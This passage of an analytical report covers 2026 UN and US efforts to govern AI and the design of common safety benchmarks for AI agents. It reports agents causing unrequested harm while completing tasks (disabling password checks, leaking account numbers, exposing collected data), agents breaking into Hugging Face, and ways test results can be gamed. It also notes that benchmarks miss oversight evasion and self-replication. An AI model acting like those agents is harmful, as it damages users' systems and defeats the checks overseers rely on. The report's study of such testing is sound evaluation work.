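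Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the summit two months later, on 23 November, in Bridgetown. By then, according to Global Issues' preview of the meeting, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person or online, including a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome, so the summit would not bind any government.

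In his address, Guterres asked states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks within the next year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the call he announced to reporters at the close was more modest, asking member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. Diplomats needed most of a year just to agree on the UN Panel's terms of reference, so finishing a negotiation within a year would be much harder than starting one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

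He outlined a framework with six elements, which allAfrica lists. Countries would share safety measures, test systems in similar ways, and set clear standards and safeguards. The framework would also include minimum rules on transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage all this alone. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), which paraphrases his speech, he also asked for "comparable assessments" and common terminology but ruled out a single model for every country. This is less than a common benchmark, because two institutes can make their assessments comparable by describing their methods and results in the same way, even if their tasks differ.

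Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The same report says the summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, and an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

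### What the framework leaves open

The six elements are broad headings that leave most of the difficult choices open. Governments would still have to decide which properties to test, who may test them, what access companies must give, who pays, what happens when a model does badly, and what the UN Panel does. Guterres hinted at the panel's role when he pointed to its new brief on building AI capacity, published the day before, which recommends that countries test AI in their own languages to find out where it is unsafe. allAfrica quotes the finding that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. The recommendation suggests that the panel would continue to advise on testing.

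The proposal's term "independent oversight" is vague. Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN's technology office, said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Without a treaty or regulation behind it, an overseer could publish criticism but could not demand a model, inspect a company's records or stop a release. It might still be worth having, since publishing criticism is also the only power the UN Panel has.

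The word "models" is also too narrow, because the UN Panel's members want evaluators to examine whole deployed systems. If governments wrote the framework around models alone, they could approve the model inside the office agent without examining the agent's email tool.

### What governments said in Geneva

Governments had already discussed common tests at the first Global Dialogue, in a session on safe AI on 7 July. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-generated transcript, shows that nearly everyone wanted "interoperability", meaning that national systems should be able to use each other's evidence. Very few wanted identical rules, and Brazil, Ethiopia and Australia explicitly said that countries should keep their own approaches.

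Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, who co-chaired the session with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, offered the most concrete plan. She said the world had enough principles but lacked a common way to prove that anyone was applying them. Before the next Dialogue, she wanted governments to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating AI in many languages. She also wanted them to work towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates.

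Mutual recognition is by far the most ambitious item. It means that a regulator in San José would accept a test done in Seoul as if its own staff had done it. Unlike adopting common terms, mutual recognition requires governments to trust one another, because if a careless institute passed a dangerous agent, every country that recognised its tests would let the agent in.

Delegates disagreed more openly about who should write the tests. Pakistan's representative complained that a few states and companies were setting benchmarks through national institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and wanted the UN to develop safety norms instead, saying, "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." France wanted UN organisations to take a leading part in drafting common safety standards and called for independent evaluation of models before their release. Latvia asked for shared evaluation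 methods and open benchmarks that reflect more languages and cultures. Britain's minister said countries were already working out common methods through Britain's own institute and the Network, and Australia preferred to build on existing standards, such as those from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

A European Union official compared AI with civil aviation, which is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. The comparison is imperfect because everybody agrees on what a plane crash is, but there is no such agreement on what counts as an AI failure. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates warned, by contrast, that a single standard could sink to the lowest common denominator. Her concern is realistic for any test that many governments have to approve, because they can most easily agree on tasks that every important company's agent already passes.

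The session does not amount to a UN position. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summarised the two days, and *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), reproduces their findings. They found four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise and wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Common testing is not among them, although the last includes support for "inclusive and interoperable approaches". The co-chairs also call the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which suggests that governments were more willing to meet at the UN than to let it test them.

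### Earlier designs

The AI standards exchange that the UN's advisory body proposed in 2024 was a weaker instrument. An institute could have used its register of definitions and measurement standards to learn that four leak tests existed and how each defined a leak, but the exchange would not have run the tests. It would also have looked for gaps that needed new standards. The General Assembly left the exchange out of the 2025 resolution, but something like its register has since appeared. In Geneva, a representative of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said an AI standards exchange database could be one starting point for common rules.

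His own company's experience shows why a list is not enough. Infosys operates in many countries and tried to use AI to match their requirements to one another. The attempt failed because ordinary words such as "transparency" mean different things in different rules. In ISO's standards, he said, it means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company must produce evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore satisfy one requirement and fail the other. He concluded that somebody has to compare the individual controls in each set of rules, which are several levels more detailed than the principles.

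The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) goes further than a register by proposing a roadmap for the Dialogue, with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one. One annex would set out a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Annexes would suit testing because diplomats could settle the general commitments once and let specialists revise the technical parts as models improve. The roadmap would also tie evaluation to fairer access to AI, which would give poorer countries a reason to take part.

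*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also argues for a system centred on the UN. A Chinese-led group wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The paper is dated November 2025 and reached a wider readership as a preprint a year later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

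Zeng and colleagues mainly argue that no country can protect itself alone, because AI's risks cross the borders where its rules end. They report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase probably comes from wider use of AI and closer attention to its failures, so it doesn't show that individual systems became more dangerous. Zeng and colleagues also criticise export controls, which they say may undermine the technological advantage of the countries that impose them. This criticism makes the paper less useful as a neutral basis for agreement, because American officials would have to accept it along with the case for cooperation.

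The paper also mentions China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It is unclear how a separate organisation would fit with a system centred on the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China as wanting to build alternative institutions for AI governance. If China moved its tests to the new organisation and the United States kept its own tests domestic, the UN could endorse a common method that neither leading country used.

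### Common rules for agents

The proposals are less detailed on AI agents. No speaker at the Geneva session on safe AI proposed a specific benchmark for agent safety, though several suggested parts of one. Bogantes wanted each agent to have a verifiable identity, a traceable record of who authorised it, permissions that software can read, and a way to revoke them. All of these could become test items. For example, a tester could withdraw the office agent's permission to make payments halfway through a task and check whether it stops.

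A representative of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, proposed that standards should become stricter as agents become more autonomous, and compared this with the levels used for self-driving cars, which run from 0 to 5. An agent that only drafts emails would not need the same tests as one that controls an energy grid. But a buyer can make an agent more autonomous in a minute by switching off the requirement for human approval, so its level would have to depend on how the buyer has set it up.

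The UN could also be too late. The co-founder of a software company told the session about the Model Context Protocol, a technical specification for connecting AI systems to other software. Developers previously had to build every connection separately. He said the protocol became the industry standard within 18 months of publication because it solved this problem. But it lacked a proper way to check whether an agent was authorised to act, and developers had to add one later. The example can support either side, because industry produced a common standard faster than any committee of governments could have, but left out a safety feature that governments would probably have asked for.

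### From a leak rate to the Global Dialogue

None of these proposals describes the whole route a test result would take to the UN Panel, but that route can be pieced together from what the institutes already do and what the resolution allows. The table uses the invented office agent as its example.

| Step | What it would involve | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Institutes agree that an account number in any outgoing message, including an image, is a leak | Proposed: Guterres and Costa Rica want common terms |
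| Tasks | Staged invoices with fraudulent messages, in many languages | In part: the Network's members assembled tasks for a joint exercise |
| Harness and scoring rule | The same tools, memory, limits and instructions for scorers | In part: the members set them for that exercise, but their 2026 guidance excludes agents |
| Repeated runs | Several attempts at each invoice | In part: ten attempts in the joint cybersecurity tests, but only one per language in the leak and fraud tests |
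| Replication | Another country's institute repeats the test | Agreed in principle: members support publishing enough detail for others to do it |
| Statement of confidence | A range for the leak rate and a judgement of how far to trust it | Proposed for the panel's findings by its critics |
| The panel's report | Members weigh the result with other evidence | Yes, under resolution 79/325 |
| The Global Dialogue | Governments discuss what to do | Yes, next on 3–4 May 2027 |

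The official part of the route is complete, but the technical part consists mostly of practices that institutes used once or agreed to in general terms. These gaps match those that testers have found. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, describes a workshop on AI testing where a group working on standards listed the test environment, data requirements and reproducibility among its priorities and gaps.

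Defining the harm is the step most likely to delay the others. The adviser from the United Arab Emirates told the United Nations session that no two regulators define "high-risk AI" the same way. Almost every government opposes leaks of bank details, but governments are likely to disagree about an agent that helps a journalist contact a banned organisation. A common benchmark would probably have to begin with harms that all governments recognise, such as theft and fraud, and leave the contested ones to national tests.

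The choice of tasks can also produce a false consensus. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, found in her research on auditing algorithms that less than 5% of a benchmark might represent most of the world's people. Researchers who relied on such benchmarks thought they were making progress. If the UN endorsed a test with the same fault, the error would spread to countries that had avoided it.

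Replication justifies the cost of a second institute. Suppose the first institute counts 8 leaks in 200 attempts, or 4%, and the second counts 18 in 200, or 9%. If both were measuring the same leak rate and the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this wide only about 4% of the time. The institutes should therefore look for a difference in their harnesses or scoring before they report anything. If the second institute had found 12 leaks instead, chance could easily explain the gap, and the two could pool their results into a rate of 5%.

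The statement of confidence needs a comparison with real offices, which neither institute can supply. Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, said in Geneva that countries trust one another's weather data because they have exchanged it under common standards for more than 150 years and can compare every forecast with the actual weather. A benchmark is also a kind of forecast. If an agent leaks in 4% of staged cases, somebody has to find out how often it leaks in real ones, and nobody can do that without the incident reports that Guterres asked for in Bridgetown. The adviser from the Emirates said that organisations currently collect incidents separately and have no shared infrastructure for reporting them.

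The route should be easier to set up than a new UN agency for two reasons. First, the panel may analyse any existing research, so an institute only has to publish its results and doesn't need permission to submit them. Second, the panel can use the benchmark without endorsing it. Its members can write that two institutes found a leak rate of about 5% and add that the staged fraudsters were crude.

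Time is a bigger obstacle. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page says the panel's next annual report will inform the meeting in May 2027, less than six months after the Bridgetown summit. In the last joint exercise on agents, the members took about six months just to get from their first published results to the full account. A benchmark that institutes began designing after the summit would therefore probably miss the 2027 report and reach the Dialogue in 2028, by which time companies may have replaced the agents it tested. A thematic brief would be quicker.

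### Evidence, reporting format or condition for release

How good the benchmark must be depends on what governments do with it, and their speeches rarely distinguish between three possible uses.

The least demanding use of a benchmark result is as evidence in the UN Panel's report. If the panel's members want to tell governments that office agents still leak bank details, 8 leaks in 200 attempts are enough, provided the leaks were real and the panel describes the test. It doesn't matter much whether the true rate is 3% or 7%. The members can also put a doubtful result beside better ones, or leave it out.

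A common reporting format requires more, because readers will use it to compare agents. Suppose one company reports a leak rate of 3% and another 6%, but the first tested its agent with an email filter and the second without. Readers can't meaningfully compare these rates unless the format requires both companies to say whether they used a filter. The format would also need to record the model version, the languages, who did the scoring and the number of attempts. Without the number of attempts, a company could run the test five times and report only the best result.

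The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched through the G7 group of wealthy democracies, is a precedent. It has a voluntary code of conduct and a framework in which companies report how they manage risks. In Geneva, Japan's delegate said that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed its principles, and France's delegate said that 56 companies had signed up. Japan has also compared the process with a framework for advanced models used in Southeast Asia and found many more similarities than gaps. That is encouraging for a common format, though companies find it easier to describe their procedures in similar words than to publish scores that rank them.

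If governments make a passing score a condition for release, small errors in the test become serious. For example, they might ban office agents with a leak rate of 5% or more, and pass an agent if it leaks fewer than 10 times in 200 attempts. An agent with a true leak rate of 6% would then pass by luck about 23% of the time, while one with a true rate of 4% would wrongly fail about 28% of the time. The tester would need roughly 1,500 attempts to bring both error rates down to about 5%. If the company could submit the unsafe agent to the 200-attempt test three times and keep its best result, the agent's chance of passing would rise from 23% to about 55%.

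Even with more attempts, the benchmark would have to stay valid when companies train their agents for it, which they have a strong reason to do if their product depends on a pass. The agent may also change after the test, for example when a customer gives it a new tool. A UN Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told the Geneva session that benchmarks give an initial understanding of a system but are not sufficient for agents, whose tools, data and safeguards vary from one setting to another. She also wanted evidence from real use, and thought that a system should not be deployed if its risk exceeds a threshold set by the government. Together, the two opinions mean that a benchmark score alone should not decide a release.

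Somebody would also have to choose the 5% limit. Governments cannot learn from an experiment how many leaks are acceptable, and a bank may want a much lower limit than a small shop. The UN Panel cannot set the limit, because its reports must be non-prescriptive.

Some leaders already want conditions of this sort, although not all of the conditions depend on a test. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Mottley said that Barbados should be able to cut off a model in an emergency and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". Her proposal may be more practical for a small country, because Barbados could demand an off switch without measuring how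 often an agent misbehaves, though it would still have to check that the switch works.

Guterres's wording fits more than one of these uses. "Comparable assessments" could mean a reporting format, which many governments in Geneva seemed ready to accept. "Independent evaluation and oversight" sounds closer to a condition for release, which would need a much better test and a body with the power to enforce the result. If negotiators leave both phrases in the text unexplained, governments that want only the reporting format may refuse the whole framework because they fear it also sets a condition for release.

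## The view that the UN should stay out

The United States government objects to a UN role in governing AI even when that role includes no condition for release. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained why in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argues that fear kept the world from using nuclear power properly for decades and could do the same to AI. He says governance "must be local", with rules for particular sectors and uses, because countries have different needs. He also argues that central bodies acting in the name of safety make it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He thinks a developing country gains more from adopting the best technology available and adapting it to its own languages than from joining international efforts that are "purely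 symbolic". He considers American technology the best, and in the same speech he announced financing for countries that import it.

The administration is open to some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. He said in June that the administration had not yet decided how to do so.

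### The vote of 12 February

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, which means only that no government asked for a vote. The American delegation could have asked for one. On the same day, it called a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only delegation to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

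The United States changed course when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States stated its "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and asked for a recorded vote. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and reports that she also complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

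The 117 votes in favour included those of Russia, China, many developing countries and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian member but still joined a European Union statement that welcomed the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, and Mexico regretted that anyone had called a vote.

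The United States was therefore almost alone, but its complaint about the selection has some merit. António Guterres answered by citing the number of candidates and the review by three UN bodies. That shows the search was wide, but not why these 40 people were better than the rest.

### Authority

Lovelace mainly argued that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." This is a weak objection to the panel, which cannot dictate anything. The European Union reminded the co-chairs in June that the panel would "not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy", according to UN Transcripts. India's ambassador welcomed the panel's work but wanted it "firmly anchored" in the mandate that governments had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The panel's supporters and its chief opponent want much the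 same limit on its authority.

The American list of proper UN tasks does not clearly exclude the panel either, because it includes human rights, one of the panel's seven domains. A critic could reply that the list also includes peace and security, and that the UN has kept the panel away from military AI, the part of the subject closest to the UN's original purpose.

Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. If a company in one country sells an office agent that leaks bank details in thirty others, the buyers' governments share a problem. That is a good reason to cooperate, but it does not show that the UN should organise the work. The sovereignty argument is also stronger against the framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown, because independent oversight of advanced models goes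 well beyond reviewing research.

### Speed and politics

American officials have objected more to the UN's politics than to its pace. Kratsios warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", and Lovelace said that authoritarian regimes seeking "controlled surveillance societies" might influence international bodies. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, supports the panel but made the frankest remark about the UN's slowness. When she opened the June briefing, she contrasted how "bureaucratic and slow" the UN can be with the speed of AI.

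The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is a decent answer to the objection about speed, although Oweke points out that these faster briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. On politics, Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments cannot change the panel's text, so a hostile one has to persuade the scientists or influence its own nationals among them.

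A benchmark that governments had to approve would have no such protection. Delegates could bargain over every task and definition of harm, and would have to bargain again whenever the test needed revising. The argument from politics therefore supports keeping diplomats away from the test items, but it is a weak argument against a panel that only reviews the items.

### Who gains from common tests

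Another possible argument is that common tests would become rules that favour either today's leading companies or America's rivals. No prominent critic seems to have made this argument about tests in particular, but American officials have raised both concerns in other contexts. Kratsios said that AI policy focused on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Nextgov quotes, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

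The worry that compulsory testing favors incumbents is reasonable. If an evaluation costs $300,000, a start-up with annual revenue of $3 million spends 10% of its revenue on the test, while a company with revenue of $30 billion spends 0.001%. But a common test would help small companies if it replaced separate national tests, and hurt them if it were added to those tests.

Staying away does not obviously help the United States against its rivals. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy. This is hard to do from outside those bodies. Washington also does not oppose common standards as such. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an industry-led AI Agent Standards Initiative to support open and secure standards for agents. He objects much more to the UN's role in writing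 standards than to having them.

### Secrets

Test results can also expose security secrets. This may be the best argument against a common UN test, yet no government or prominent critic appears to have used it publicly against the UN. Suppose a tester publishes that the office agent leaked the account number in 8 of 200 attempts. A fraudster learns very little from that figure, but could reuse the eight messages that worked if the tester published them too. For tests of hacking or of knowledge about weapons, even the list of tasks may be dangerous, and a body with staff from rival states would be a risky place to keep it.

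The panel itself creates little of this risk because it works from published research. A common benchmark could reduce the risk by covering leaks and fraud, leaving tests of attack skills to national institutes, and publishing totals without the successful messages. Outsiders could not fully check those totals, but that is probably acceptable for the most dangerous capabilities, and the opponents are right that the UN is the wrong place to test those.

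### The White House accord

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government review new models before release for cybersecurity and national security risks. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

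Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces the accord's four layers in full. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

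This measures less than it may seem to. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That is close to a safeguard test, but the company decides what those safeguards are intended to do. An auditor could confirm that the office agent's email filter blocks account numbers as designed without learning how often the agent tries to send one. The companies measure capability and propensity themselves, under the first layer.

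They also have no common standard of measurement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited in Nautilus' *Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that terms such as "alignment" are undefined and have no proposed measure. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which Elon Musk of xAI described as "grading each other's homework". Six of the largest companies in the field will be writing the standards, which should trouble anyone worried about incumbents at least as much as a UN benchmark would.

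The auditors' independence is uncertain too. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. A firm might audit controls it had helped to design. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

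The audit results need not be public. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, and in those passages the auditors report to the board committee and no company promises to publish anything. This undermines the best case for the accord, which is Townhall's argument that the market will enforce it because companies that release unsafe AI risk lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. Customers cannot avoid a company because of a bad audit they never see, so they could respond only after the harm was done.

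The accord also has no penalty for a company that ignores it. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, carried by Homeland Security News Wire, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and no one can prove that a company has broken a belief. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because in a later sentence the companies say they are "committed to doing this".

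The accord's vagueness has one advantage, since a rulebook prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Private testers can also move faster than an annual UN report. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines a conventional audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. A buyer would still need to know what the testers had examined and left out.

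The American government will also write its own assessment. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the group's announcement on 4 October, its report is due around the start of February 2027, three months before the UN Panel's next annual report is due at the Global Dialogue.

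### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But a warning about one incident does not measure how often such incidents happen, and neither the dialogue nor the channel is a testing programme. The two governments will probably keep most of what they exchange confidential, so other countries would learn little from it.

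The arrangement could still lead to common measurement. Shortly before the announcement, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that a pact between the two countries could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two governments would need to define those signs the same way. If one counts any escape from a test environment and the other counts only attacks on real systems, they will apply the brakes at different times. The most influential safety test in the world might therefore come from two governments, with no say for the other 191 UN members.

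Baerbock responded to such arrangements by saying that no country or company should write the rules alone. But the two approaches are compatible, because rivals can use a private channel for emergencies while the panel tells everyone else what the public evidence shows.

### A panel without Washington

The United States is widely thought to hold most of the world's computing power for AI, and its lead is unlikely to disappear soon. Kratsios said that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. It is unclear how much a panel can achieve against US wishes.

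Despite the objection, the panel can read American research, and Americans can help write its reports. The panel's two American members are Vipin Kumar, who studies AI and data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. Their membership does not imply Washington's consent, and they cannot order a company to hand over a model.

The panel's audience also includes foreign customers, whom American companies care about. Kratsios says that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. If enough foreign ministries and hospitals asked for independent test results before buying an AI agent, companies would have a commercial reason to provide them, whatever the US government thought of the UN. This would be the kind of market discipline that Townhall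 recommends, except that buyers could see the test results.

American opposition would damage a common test more than it would damage the panel. Outsiders can test models that anyone can download, and can usually pay to use other released models. To test unreleased models, they need the developer's consent and, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September, the US government's tolerance. A UN benchmark might therefore miss systems that companies are still testing internally, such as those behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

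## Whether benchmarks can measure the safety of AI agents

Who runs a common test matters only if the test measures what governments want to know. Measuring that is harder for agents than for chatbots. A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent changes files, sends messages and moves money, and the damage may be somewhere the tester did not look. An agent can also cause harm while doing exactly what the user asked.

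### How one benchmark counts harm

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software, addresses the second problem. Each task pairs a harmless request with a designated harmful outcome that the user did not ask for. In a hypothetical task, the user asks the agent to make a login page load faster, and the designated harm is that the page stops checking passwords. After the agent finishes, separate checks determine whether it completed the request and whether the harm occurred.

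A task can therefore end in four ways, since the agent can succeed or fail and can cause the harm or avoid it. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completed without causing the harm. The harmful success rate is the share it completed while causing it. The two rates add up to the agent's completion rate.

The designers tested four agents they considered stronger than the AI models that had helped build the benchmark. Every agent completed more than 89% of the tasks, and the average was above 95%. But harmful success rates ranged from 50.7% to 72.0%, and the safe success rate averaged only 37.0%. On average, then, roughly 58 of every 95 completed tasks, or 61%, also produced the harm, which a customer who checked only that the software worked would have missed.

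These figures do not show that coding agents do damage in most of their everyday work, because every task in the benchmark includes a harm the agent can trigger, and most ordinary tasks probably don't. The second check also detects only the designated harm, so an agent that avoids it but deletes the user's backups could still get full marks. The results are still strong evidence that a high completion rate does not indicate safety.

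### One agent, several scores

An agent that can't do a task often can't cause harm either, and benchmarks handle this in different ways. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that carry out long plans on a computer, divides the number of safe runs by the total number of safe and unsafe runs. It leaves out runs that failed for technical reasons, unless the agent had already done something unsafe. Other testers count every task, including failures.

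The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares two invented agents on 100 tasks. The strong one has 37 safe successes, 58 harmful successes and 5 harmless failures, which is close to the average in *VeriHarm-Bench*. The weak one has 12 safe successes, 8 harmful successes and 80 harmless failures.

| Scoring rule | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without harm, as a share of all tasks | 42% | 92% |
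| Tasks completed safely, as a share of all tasks | 37% | 12% |
| Tasks completed safely, as a share of completed tasks | 39% | 60% |

The weak agent wins by the first rule and loses by the second, mainly because it hardly does anything. The third rule comes closest to measuring propensity, but its figure for the weak agent is based on only 20 tasks, probably the easiest ones. A benchmark that published only one of the three figures would mislead some readers.

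*Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones to separate safety from incompetence. It counts harmful actions only in pairs where the model completed the harmless request, which at least shows that the model can use tools of that kind. The results exclude five models used to develop the scoring. In the remaining 2,323 pairs, the models acted harmfully 11.24% of the time. As the paper acknowledges, the two requests in a pair differ in more than their ethics, so a model that completes the harmless request could still fail at the harmful one through incompetence.

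A benchmark's overall score also depends on its mix of tasks. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models on cases where a safe way to fulfil the request exists and on cases where none does, so the agent has to do something other than comply. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of the first kind and 26.8% to 40.0% of the second. A model with rates of 6% and 33% would have an overall unsafe rate of 19.5% on an even mix of cases, but 11.4% if only one case in five had no safe path. Neither mix is obviously right, because nobody knows how often agents encounter each kind in real use.

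More capable agents are not necessarily safer. On *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the most capable model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 for safety, while GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 59.5 and 58.6. The safety score gives credit for completing tasks and deducts for unsafe behaviour, so it doesn't measure safety alone. Kimi's lower score is still notable because the credit for completing tasks should have favoured the most capable model. Much of the unsafe behaviour came from doing too much, such as collecting information from several services and then exposing it. The agents were also better at rejecting obvious attacks than at handling risks within normal work. The invented office agent might therefore reject an obvious scam but attach the wrong bank statement to a routine email.

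### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Most AI safety benchmarks have tested something simpler than these examples. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), a review first released in January 2026, examined 210 of them. It found that 89% use fixed data and 68% test single exchanges, in which the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. About 81% test only for risks that their designers defined in advance, and only two test for entirely unforeseen risks.

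Two institutes need fixed tasks to compare their results, even if some models have memorised them, so the 89% is less damning than it sounds. The 68% is more serious for agents, because a single exchange cannot show what an agent does at its thirtieth step, after reading a fraudster's message and running into an error. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative, and their review covered safety benchmarks of every kind, including many for chatbots.

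They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on simple pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity scale. On most of the others, an agent that leaks one phone number gets the same score as one that empties a bank account.

A pass rate also leaves out how often the dangerous situation arises. The reviewers suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each type of request is in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, the refusal rate was 97.8% for requests about self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content. Those rates look fairly similar. But the first type made up 0.05% of real requests and the second 5.93%, so by this formula the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's own table gives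 a much lower figure for sexual content and a much higher one for violence than its formula produces, probably because of a calculation error.)

The same calculation applies to the office agent. If it leaks the account number in response to 5% of fraudulent messages, a firm that receives 20 such messages a year can expect one leak, and a firm that receives 2,000 can expect 100. A benchmark can measure the leak rate, but each firm needs its own count of fraudulent messages to estimate how many leaks it will have.

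### Tracing a claim about loss of control

Benchmarks may also miss the most serious dangers. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (August 2026) repeated a finding from an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that capabilities central to losing control of AI had received "zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus". These capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development.

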